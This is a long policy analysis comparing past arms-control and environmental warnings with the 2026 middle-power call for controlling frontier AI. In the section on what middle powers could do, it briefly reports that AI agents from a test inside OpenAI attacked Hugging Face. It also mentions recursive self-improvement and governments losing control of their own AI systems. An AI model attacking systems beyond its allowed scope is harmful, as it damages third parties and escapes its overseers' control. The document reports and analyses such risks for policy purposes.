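The closest precedent for middle powers spreading an official warning is the humanitarian initiative on nuclear weapons. It began in 2010, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including its five nuclear-armed members, expressed concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. In May 2012 sixteen governments made a joint statement on the subject, and others joined later versions.

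In April 2012 Jonas Gahr Støre, then Norway's foreign minister, announced that his country would host a conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. He launched the call on AI fourteen years later. The conference took place in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 governments attended. Doctors, physicists and relief agencies explained what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, and concluded that no state or aid organisation could cope with the aftermath. Further conferences followed in Mexico in February 2014 and in Vienna that December.

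At Vienna, Austria promised to work to "fill the legal gap" by seeking the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons, and invited others to join what became the Humanitarian Pledge. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations, and in July 2017 the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It came into force in January 2021.

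| Step | States in support | Approximate share of UN members | Nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint statement, May 2012 | 16 | 8% | 0 |
| Joint statement, October 2013 | 125 | 65% | 0 |
| Joint statement, April 2015 | 159 | 82% | 0 |
| Humanitarian Pledge | 127 | 66% | 0 |
| Vote to adopt the treaty, July 2017 | 122 | 63% | 0 |
| Members of the treaty, end of 2025 | 74 | 38% | 0 |

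The warning spread from 8% of states to 82% in three years, but support fell as states were asked to commit to more. Japan endorsed the warning in 2013 but voted against starting negotiations in 2016, because it relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence. Before a first vote in a General Assembly committee that October, the United States urged its NATO allies to vote no. All of them did except the Netherlands, which abstained, then attended the talks and cast the only vote against the finished treaty. Norway stayed away from the talks. Its government had changed seven months after the Oslo conference, and the country has not joined the treaty since Støre became prime minister in 2021.

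The initiative shows that governments can turn a shared warning into a binding rule. Austria and its partners used the warning to shift the discussion from deterrence, on which the nuclear powers were the acknowledged experts, to burns, fallout and hospitals, on which every government could speak. The treaty probably would not exist without the conferences, though many of the same states had wanted a ban for decades.

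The nuclear ban treaty has had little visible effect on the weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 14,900 nuclear warheads in January 2017 and about 12,200 in January 2025, but the fall came mainly from Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. China's stockpile rose from about 270 to about 600 over the same years. Supporters of the ban expect it to work slowly, by making the weapons shameful. They have some evidence in ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, which said in January 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, but the Dutch government still refuses to sign the treaty.

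Membership passed a third of all states, but no cascade followed among the critical states. The nuclear case therefore supports Finnemore and Sikkink's condition that critical states must adopt a norm, and is evidence that passing the one-third threshold is not enough.

### Landmines: real effects and a reversal

Middle powers had done better with landmines. In October 1996, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates by inviting them back to sign a total ban on antipersonnel mines by the end of the following year. About 50 governments at the conference supported a ban. By May 1997 around 60 did, close to a third of all states, and in December 122 signed the treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink used this as an example of a cascade. The United States did not join after negotiators rejected its requests for exceptions, including one for Korea.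 Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

This treaty changed what its members did. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines, but by 2024 only twelve were listed as producers in Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' annual survey. The survey recorded about 25 people killed or injured each day by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about nine in 2013. The figure had risen again to about 17 in 2024, largely because of wars in countries such as Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

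In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower argued that the landmine ban affected even governments that rejected it, which increasingly felt obliged to explain their use of mines or to limit it. The United States used almost none after 1991 and for years moved towards the treaty's terms. Not all of this restraint came from the treaty, because the United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before anyone signed. Mines are also cheap weapons that a rich army can replace, so giving them up was a far smaller sacrifice for the United States than giving up nuclear weapons would be.

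The retreat began after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it would leave too, and its parliament approved this by 157 votes to 18. The three Baltic states' membership ended in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines.

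These countries had to wait only six months after giving notice before they could leave. They were also bordering states with the same fear, so the timing doesn't prove that one persuaded the next, but announcing the decision together made it less embarrassing. Governments can influence one another to abandon a norm in the same ways they influence one another to adopt it. In the countries most afraid of Russia, the ban had not reached the stage Finnemore and Sikkink describe, where people take a norm for granted. About 160 states remain members.

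Alexander Stubb was Finland's president when it left the treaty. His reason was defensible, and any government that signed a treaty on AI could give the same one if it came to believe that a hostile neighbour was ahead.

### Where AI stands by these tests

The September 2026 call had signatories from 20 countries, about a tenth of the UN's 193 members. Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third would require 65. None of the other joint texts on AI did better on both of their tests.

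| Text | Countries | Share of UN members | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 | 14% | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | 58 | 30% | No | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 2026 | 20 | 10% | No | No |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 | 3% | No | No |

The number of countries that endorsed the September call is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put it at 21 the day after the launch. In late October Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr wrote that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Even if those leaders all came from different countries, they would represent about 16% of UN members. Counting every EU country because von der Leyen signed for the Commission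 would raise the launch figure to 39 countries, or 20%, but her signature did not commit the 19 EU governments that had not signed themselves.

The only text endorsed by close to a third of governments contained no warning of catastrophe, and the only warning that both critical states endorsed required nothing of them. Support seems to fall as the text becomes more demanding, as it did with nuclear weapons. But far fewer governments have endorsed the AI texts than the 159 that endorsed the nuclear warning, which suggests that organisers haven't yet tried to collect signatures on that scale. Støre and Stubb approached leaders in the days before a UN meeting, whereas the humanitarian initiative held three conferences over nearly two years. A low count after two months is weak evidence that most governments would refuse.

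The absence of the United States and China is a stronger objection. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science policy, told the UN that rapid progress was no reason to restrict AI "with new structures of global governance" (translated from reporter.gr's account). According to the same account, the countries pressing hardest for rules mostly use frontier AI rather than build it. The landmine ban shrank production because enough producers joined it. Very few countries have a company that builds frontier models, so middle powers have no similar group of producers to recruit one at a time.

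### What middle powers could still do

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats the call as a promising sign that these countries are building networks to coordinate on safe AI and urges Britain to help lead them. Others have set out the means middle powers might use, the most concrete being testing, markets and chips.

Britain has the strongest claim to a role in testing AI models. In September Burnham told reporters that AISI's expertise and the country's ties with Europe, the United States and China could make Britain an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which offers about $10 million for work on the subject, says middle powers could be neutral parties when rivals need an agreement verified. There is a precedent in arms control,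 where from 2007 Britain and Norway developed methods that would let inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how it was built. Chinese and American AI companies would need a similar assurance that inspectors wouldn't learn how their models were built. But these methods are useful only once the Chinese and American governments want an agreement, and AISI can test a company's latest model only if the company hands it over.

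LaForge and Orr put more weight on markets. They propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members let companies sell AI in their combined markets only after mandatory tests and independent audits. This would make competition favour safety, because companies often find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to make a separate product for each region. But companies may also stay out of those markets. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some of its models from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules.

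A more basic limit is that market rules apply to products. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, and recursive self-improvement would also happen inside a company before customers saw the result. To cover these cases, the importing countries would have to make market access depend on how a company trains and uses its models internally, which is a much more intrusive demand.

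Middle powers could affect AI development itself only through chips, by controlling ASML's chip-making machines. But the Dutch government has so far used its control over these machines mainly to restrict sales to China, largely at American urging. The machines also depend on American parts, including the light source, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. If the Netherlands withheld machines to slow American companies, the United States could retaliate against ASML or against Dutch access to AI. This would hurt the Netherlands so badly that a threat to withhold them is hard to believe.

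Sceptics mainly emphasise dependence, because a country that can lose its best AI over a weekend is badly placed to impose conditions on the supplier. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity and released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from everyone else, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In June, the US government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 for reasons of domestic cybersecurity. Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that it did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who lost access as "mere collateral damage".

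Middle powers also want different things. *The Middle Power Moment* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) predicts that shifting groups of them will form around particular projects, and that both superpowers will sometimes try to stop them. The club that the European Council on Foreign Relations recommends would pool money to develop AI and secure access to it. A government that joins mainly for those reasons may resist rules that slow its own programme.

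Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by acting together, though none alone can match the United States or China. That is easier to defend than the claim that they can control frontier AI, because they cannot bind the states that build it. The landmine treaty did influence states that had not joined, but that depended on those states having little to lose. The middle powers' best opportunity would come if Washington and Beijing decided to negotiate and needed tested standards, trained inspectors and a draft that neither had written. The middle powers could prepare all of these without American or Chinese permission, but so far they have mostly asked others to explore them.

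## Nuclear and biological weapons: which official statements came before treaties

Most of the leaders who asked for rules on AI in 2026 govern countries that don't build frontier models. The first joint warning about nuclear weapons, by contrast, came from the governments that had built the bomb, so it is a good test of what a warning can achieve when those issuing it control the technology.

### The warning of November 1945

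On 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Harry Truman read reporters a declaration he had signed with Prime Ministers Clement Attlee of Britain and Mackenzie King of Canada. They warned of "means of destruction hitherto unknown", against which there could be no adequate military defence and which no nation could monopolise (Truman Library transcript, 1945). They wanted the United Nations to set up a commission to propose ways to share basic science, keep atomic energy peaceful, remove atomic weapons from national armaments, and protect complying states through inspection and other safeguards.

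In December 1945 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, took the proposal to Moscow, where the Soviet government surprised him by agreeing. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the one change it insisted on was that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 24 January 1946, ten weeks after the declaration, the General Assembly created the commission by 47 votes to none, according to the voting record of the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* (1946). This was the Assembly's first resolution, and its drafters copied the declaration's four tasks almost word for word.

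The copying is unusually good evidence that an official statement influenced what came next. It doesn't show that the governments would not have negotiated without the declaration. Hiroshima had alarmed all of them, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support international control in 1944, and Truman's science adviser Vannevar Bush had drafted a plan for it in November 1945. The declaration probably influenced what the negotiators discussed more than whether they met.

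By March 1946, officials could propose things that would have sounded absurd a year earlier. That month, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel led by David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, finished the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). They called it "a place to begin". The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had persuaded the panel that inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and an inspector cannot see what its owners intend. The panel therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could seize most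 of them if the scheme collapsed.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that no other weapon in the 1940s attracted proposals for international control like those made for the atomic bomb, and that influential people in the United States, then the only country with the bomb, seriously considered giving it up. They attribute this to a spectacular new technology and a general sense of crisis. The range of politically acceptable ideas, known as the Overton window, had shifted a long way in a few months.

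Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

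Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote ended any real chance of agreement.

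### Why agreement on the danger was not enough

The United States and the Soviet Union both said publicly that the world should get rid of atomic weapons. But one side had to act first, and each proposed sequence of steps would have left one of them vulnerable to the other.

An early step in Baruch's plan was a survey of the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating, while keeping its own bombs, factories and bombers. According to a newspaper report of the final debate, republished in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the commission would have decided when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union could count on only one other vote there.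 The order of steps Gromyko proposed was no better for the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs while a much larger Soviet army stood in Europe and they had no means of finding a secret Soviet plant.

Inspection was a further difficulty because, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), monitoring thorough enough to reassure one government may also make the other easier to attack. Suppose American officials would trust a ban only if inspectors could visit 70% of Soviet industrial sites, while Soviet officials thought that showing foreigners more than 30% would give American bombers a list of targets. No inspection scheme could satisfy both, even if both sincerely wanted a ban. If the Americans needed to see only 40% and the Soviets could tolerate 50%, they could make a deal. Technology that lets governments check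 from a distance helps because it reduces the share of sites inspectors need to visit.

It's doubtful that either side was sincere for long in the 1946 negotiations. In a telegram of 26 June (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*), Smith called Gromyko's proposal disingenuous because it obscured the basic issue of inspection. He suggested recapturing "moral ascendancy" with a bolder American offer, which treats the negotiations as a contest for public approval.

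Soviet officials thought about them in much the same way. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that in October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that his country's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Joseph Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and his foreign minister soon added inspection to the Soviet proposals. Stalin's statement committed him to nothing, and the crash programme to build a bomb that he had ordered in August 1945 carried on throughout. In the same month as the interview, according to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted no outside interference or control.

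Truman had declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on the bomb, but many American officials expected to keep theirs for years and saw little reason to trade it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, thought the Soviet Union lacked good enough uranium, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

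Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch also left himself little room to compromise by overselling the importance of abolishing the veto. He had told the public that this was at the heart of his plan. Acheson and others pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, since if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission. If audience costs played a role here, they made it harder for a negotiator to drop a demand, which is different from holding a leader to a promise.

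Among those who accepted the warning, several American generals and newspaper columnists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted the United States to threaten war. Truman's government did not follow this advice, partly because the public was tired of war and partly because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

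Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved it. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* is more hopeful. It attributes the failure to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but describes the power they give up in arms control as "largely symbolic" and suggests designing agreements that make the sacrifice easier. That description doesn't fit 1946, when Stalin would have lost both the bomb he was building and the secrecy that protected the project from attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that the Americans promised to eliminate their stockpile, but only after the authority could ensure that nobody else could make a bomb.

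### Atoms for Peace and the spread of the bomb

The next American president, Dwight Eisenhower, asked for much less. On 8 December 1953 he told the General Assembly that no amount of spending on defence could guarantee a country's safety from atomic attack. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957.

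Since the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union had built its own bomb, so joining an agency no longer meant accepting an American monopoly, and Stalin had died nine months before the speech. The agency also offered poorer countries a technology they wanted. But Eisenhower had warned about nuclear war, and the agency dealt with civilian nuclear technology rather than existing arsenals. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to about 5,500 in 1957. His programme spread nuclear technology as well as inspections, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

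Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in October 1958, when his country had none and no prospect of getting any. So many governments abstained in an early vote that he withdrew his resolution. He kept raising the issue, and in December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously called for an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, nearly ten years after Aiken's first attempt, and Ireland was the first country to sign.

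In those ten years, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers (1962) and China tested a nuclear bomb (1964). The United States dropped its plan for a nuclear fleet shared by NATO members, which the Soviet Union had opposed because it might have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in Hatz's review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained by keeping the weapons from anyone else.

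Aiken's resolutions kept a proposal ready until the superpowers wanted it. It was also one they could accept, because it mainly asked countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Supporters of the 2017 nuclear ban asked the nuclear powers to disarm, and none of those powers joined. The Finnish-Norwegian call on AI is closer to the 2017 request, since it would most restrain American and Chinese companies.

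The Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. America's protection of its allies, the cost of a bomb and the treaty may all have kept the number down.

### Eight weeks to a test ban

Kennedy also gave the speech that was followed most quickly by a treaty. On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he announced talks in Moscow on a nuclear test ban and said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

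The eight weeks between Kennedy's speech and the treaty are misleading, though, because efforts to ban testing began years earlier. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in April 1954, after fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal negotiations started in 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy about a ban in December 1962, and the two had agreed to hold new talks before Kennedy announced them in his speech. The speech therefore resembles the ferry-safety example, in which a prime minister speaks because she has decided to act. It may still have helped, since Soviet newspapers printed it and Kennedy needed two-thirds of the US Senate to approve a treaty.

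Disagreement over inspections nearly prevented this agreement too. To tell underground tests from earthquakes, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The negotiators therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. After the treaty, both superpowers tested only underground, and they carried out more tests than they had before it.

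### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Of all these statements, Richard Nixon's on biological weapons is the closest in content to a warning about losing control of AI. On 25 November 1969 he said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He ended the American programme to develop them and ordered the existing stocks destroyed, without waiting for other countries to do the same. In April 1972, governments signed a convention banning biological weapons.

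Nixon gave up little when he renounced biological weapons, because his advisers considered them unreliable in battle and the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons. The army's testing had also become an embarrassment after thousands of sheep died near a nerve gas testing site in Utah in 1968. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons the year before Nixon's speech, so he did not start the negotiations. The Soviet Union held out until March 1971 for a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. Still, Nixon's decision made the British proposal much easier to take seriously, because it showed that a country with a large programme could do without one.

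The convention had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme in secret, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better.

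Nixon backed his renunciation of biological weapons by closing laboratories and destroying weapons, but he failed to convince the people who mattered most, because they had no way to check it. The case counts as a success if the test is whether a binding rule quickly followed the statement, but not if the rule also had to be obeyed, since the second most important signatory broke it on a huge scale.

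### One sentence, said several times

Ronald Reagan told Americans in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He repeated the sentence to Congress in January 1984, two months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. On 21 November 1985, at the end of a summit in Geneva, he and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, included it in a joint statement. Two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, and each had inspectors living beside a missile factory in the other's territory.

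Reagan had proposed the treaty's main idea in 1981, before the joint statement, when he offered to give up these missiles if the Soviet Union did. The main change since then was Gorbachev. He wanted to spend less on weapons, had halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in February 1987 stopped insisting that any missile deal also limit American work on missile defence. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 seems to have strengthened his fear of nuclear war. The joint statement may have helped him defend concessions at home, but it also resulted from the change that produced the treaty.

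On 3 January 2022, shortly before a planned conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later, and within days Vladimir Putin announced that he had put his nuclear forces on special alert. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. That November Russia withdrew its ratification of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. New START expired in February 2026. The INF Treaty had already ended in 2019, when the United States left it after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

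Leaders used the same sentence under very different conditions. No agreement followed in 1982 or 1984, a major one followed in 1985, and existing agreements fell apart after 2022. The sentence therefore can't have been enough by itself to produce one, but it could still have been useful in 1985, when both speakers wanted a deal.

### How long the treaties took

Each delay in the table runs from the statement to the first signatures. The column on unilateral steps records whether at least one speaker showed restraint without waiting for the other side.

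| Statement | Treaty | Delay | Speaker held the weapon | Unilateral step | Verification | Recent crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truman, Attlee and King, 1945 | None | – | Yes | No | Not agreed | Hiroshima |
| Eisenhower, 1953 | IAEA statute | 2.9 years | Yes | No | Limited | No |
| Aiken, 1958 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 9.7 years | No | No | Yes | Not until Cuba, 1962 |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 8 weeks | Yes | Yes | From a distance | Cuba |
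| Nixon, 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention | 2.4 years | Yes | Yes | None | No |
| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | INF Treaty | 2.0 years | Yes | Yes | Yes | War scare of 1983 |
| Five nuclear powers, 2022 | None in the next four years | – | Yes | No | None | No |

The delay between a speech and a treaty mostly reflects how far along negotiations already were. Kennedy spoke near the end of a process that had lasted nine years since Nehru's appeal, while Aiken spoke at the beginning of a different one. A short delay is therefore not evidence that the speech was powerful, and may even mean that the speaker was announcing a decision.

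Treaties were more closely associated with unilateral steps than with any other factor. Such steps accompanied three of the five statements that preceded treaties and neither of the two that failed. This may be partly because leaders take these steps when they already want an agreement, in which case the step reveals their own intentions as much as it changes their rival's. Holding the weapon seems to bring a treaty sooner, since Aiken, whose country had no nuclear weapons, waited longest, but the speakers' countries also held the weapon in both failures. The Baruch Plan failed even though the worst use of nuclear weapons in history had happened only months before.

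The effect of verification is harder to judge, because verification is one of the things negotiators have to agree on. In 1963 the superpowers banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. In 1972 they agreed to ban biological weapons without any system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly kept its program. Verification seems to matter most for whether governments keep a rule, but it can also affect whether they agree to one, because a government that expects the other side to cheat has less reason to sign.

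These cases are famous largely because treaties followed. The two superpowers signed some kind of arms control treaty at least every four years between the end of 1959 and the middle of 1979, so any speech about nuclear danger in those two decades was followed by a treaty within four years, whether or not the speech had any influence. Historians have had little reason to remember appeals that produced no agreement. In 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister, gave the UN a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons by 2010, but India tested nuclear weapons ten years later. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, which Time described as a bold plan for aerial surveillance of all military installations. The Soviet Union rejected it as spying, and governments did not sign a treaty of that name until 1992. Because the seven cases here were chosen for their prominence, they can show how a statement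 might matter, but they can't be used to estimate how often statements do.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works in which scholars draw on nuclear history to discuss AI. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because a plan that failed for nuclear weapons can show what to avoid. She also thinks the radical proposals of 1946 make it more legitimate to discuss equally bold ones for AI, such as an international monopoly over computing power. This claim about the Overton window may be true of scholars, but her review collects their arguments and does not test whether politicians respond in the same way.

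The problem of who goes first applies well to AI. The United States leads in AI, so an immediate pause would preserve its lead, while waiting for China to catch up would give that lead away. Boudreaux and colleagues take the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals won't see such a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The conflict between inspection and security also applies to AI. Jeffrey Ding (2024), another of the scholars in the review, studied American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex technologies took a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A company that let foreign inspectors examine how it trains a model would take the same risk.

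Researchers disagree more about whether inspectors could find what they were looking for. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls the limits of the nuclear comparison obvious, since nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world. Software needs no material like uranium, but the chips that run it might play a similar role. Mauricio Baker (2023) argues that governments could reduce the difficulty of verifying AI agreements to a level they have handled with nuclear weapons, if they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time. Sastry and colleagues (2024) also favour controlling chips, because so few companies make the most advanced ones. But they admit that chips give off no radiation for detectors to find, and that anyone who gets hold of a trained model can copy it.

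Inspectors who counted chips would know how much computing a country could do, but not whether it was training a medical model or one that improves itself. AI therefore seems to lie somewhere between nuclear weapons, whose materials inspectors can weigh, and biological weapons, which a government can develop in a building that looks like a vaccine laboratory. An agreement to limit large data centres would resemble nuclear arms control. If small groups of chips became enough to build dangerous systems, the agreement would come to resemble the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years after joining it.

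Zaidi and Dafoe list several other differences. Governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies develop most AI. Nixon could order the government's own laboratories to close, but a president would need legal authority to stop a company's research. This obstacle is real but easy to overstate, since the US government used export controls to shut down one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The political obstacle may be greater, because AI is already worth a great deal to the economy, unlike atomic energy in 1946.

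Additional nuclear weapons also become less valuable as an arsenal grows. Once a country is sure that it could strike back after any attack, another thousand warheads add little to its security, so it loses little by agreeing to a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If they are right, the conditions that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty acceptable to the superpowers may never exist for AI. They also note that everybody could see what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas the risk of an AI accident is more theoretical and can sound far-fetched.

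AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that favours an agreement. The main nuclear danger to a country comes from other countries' weapons, so giving up its own alone usually makes it less safe. With AI, a country could lose control of a system it built itself and be among the victims. A government that believed this would have a reason to hold back even if its rivals did not, much as Nixon had little use for a biological weapon that might infect his own side. The nearest equivalent to his order would be an American or Chinese decision to stop a dangerous kind of AI training. Alibek's account suggests that the other government would assume the decision was a trick unless somebody could verify that the training had stopped.

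## Climate and ozone: early warnings by leaders and what followed

Leaders who warned about the climate or the ozone layer had to persuade companies and voters as well as rival states. Richard Nixon could end a weapons programme by closing the army's laboratories, but no head of government could get rid of the world's coal mines, cars and refrigerators. Leaders who warn about AI today also have to persuade all three groups.

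Margaret Thatcher warned about climate change in the late 1980s, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about 70%. By contrast, governments agreed an effective, binding treaty on ozone before any head of government had given a warning about it as prominent as Thatcher's on climate.

### The climate warnings of 1988 and 1989

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99% sure that the recent warming was not natural variation. Four days later, more than 300 scientists and officials from 46 countries met in Toronto at the Canadian government's invitation. In their closing statement, they said that humanity was conducting an experiment on the atmosphere whose consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war", and called for a cut of about 20% in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The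 statement was not binding, and by 2005 emissions had risen by about a third.

Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, took up the subject on 27 September in her *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)*. Most of the speech was about paying for research, but a few paragraphs dealt with the atmosphere. She said that people might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". She supported the ozone treaty that governments had agreed in Montreal the year before and wanted more research into cause and effect, but did not propose cutting carbon dioxide emissions.

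Crispin Tickell, Britain's ambassador to the UN, had urged Thatcher to speak. She told her audience that the president of the Maldives had impressed the danger on her at a Commonwealth meeting in 1987, when he said that his country's highest point was six feet above the sea. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*, she also had a political motive, as she was looking for new issues that year and trying to anticipate shifts in the national mood. This suggests that she was partly following the public, which fits the account of politicians given by Joseph Overton's colleagues.

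Few people saw Thatcher's speech, because no television crews came. Downing Street had expected them to bring lights, so she had to read by candlelight. According to Darwall's *Thatcher* (2013), the BBC decided that a prime minister's speech on the climate would not make the television news, although Hansen's testimony had received blanket television coverage.

Thatcher's second speech, on 8 November 1989, was far more specific. In *Speech to United Nations General Assembly (Global Environment)*, she compared the prospect of climate change to the discovery of how to split the atom. She wanted governments to have a general convention on climate change ready by 1992 and then add protocols, or more specific agreements, which "must be binding" and have effective monitoring. Otherwise, she said, countries that kept to the rules would lose business to those that didn't. She named no emissions target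 but promised a British centre for predicting climate change and £100 million for tropical forests.

### What her warnings changed

Governments opened a climate convention for signature in June 1992, just when Thatcher had proposed. But others had called for a convention before she did. The Toronto conference did so in 1988, and in May 1989 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme asked for preparations to begin. Her own government told MPs on 30 October that it had already put the proposal to the UN (Hansard, 1989). Two UN agencies had also begun planning the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments, in 1987, and it first met in November 1988. DeSmog's *How Free Market Thatcher First Called for Climate Action* (2014) describes her Royal Society speech as an endorsement of a body that others were already setting up.

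Her government was also more cautious in negotiations than she was in her speeches. The day before she spoke at the UN, a conference of environment ministers at Noordwijk in the Netherlands ended without a commitment to freeze emissions by 2000. The United States led the opposition, and Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union sided with it.

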